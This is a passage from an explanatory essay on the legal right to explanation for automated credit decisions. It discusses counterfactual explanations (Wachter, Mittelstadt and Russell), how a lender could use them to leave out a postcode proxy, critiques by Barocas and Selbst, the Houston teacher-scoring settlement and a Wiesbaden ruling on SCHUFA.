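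The district settled the case in October 2017, before trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to a press release reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. But constitutional due process binds public bodies, so our applicant could not use the same argument against a private bank.

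### Is a what-if explanation enough?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that companies can give people useful explanations without revealing how a model works inside. Their example is a person who learns that a lender refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. This can help the person understand the decision, contest it if the lender had the wrong income on file, or change the result next time. The company would have to calculate such explanations at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model.

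Wachter and colleagues believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but they wanted companies to give what-if explanations anyway. The Court of Justice has since found such a right, though its remark about what-if information is close to their proposal.

These explanations can reveal that a model's predictions depend on race. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a network that predicted how well law students would do. For two of five students, the explanation was that the network would have predicted an average score if their admission test result had been different and they had been white.

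But the method finds the smallest change that would alter the result, and which change is smallest depends on the measure used. Our applicant needs 0.43 more income or 0.38 less debt, while moving to another postcode changes the flag by 1. By this measure, reducing her debt is the smallest change, so the bank could truthfully tell her to do that and never mention her postcode.

Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies. If incomes at the bank vary twice as much as debts, a change in income counts half as much as an equal change in debt, and the bank would tell her to earn more instead. They recommend giving people several different explanations, which would make it harder for the bank to leave out the postcode. Barocas and colleagues warn that companies may resist, because enough explanations would reveal the model. A company can still choose the explanations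 that suit it as long as it decides which ones to give.

Barocas and colleagues also doubt that the advice is always usable. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time in their current job, which may count against them in the same model.

Even if the bank told our applicant about the postcode, she would not know whether the bank was right to use it. Wachter and colleagues accept that the explanations they propose do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. Selbst and Barocas argue that techniques for explaining models could satisfy existing law without helping anyone judge whether the grounds for a decision are defensible.

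The Wiesbaden court's order partly answers this objection, because it requires SCHUFA to say why its factors predict creditworthiness. If our applicant's bank had to do the same, it would need to consult its past records. It might find that borrowers in her postcode had defaulted more often, or it might have to admit that it only knew its loan officers had turned away applicants from there.
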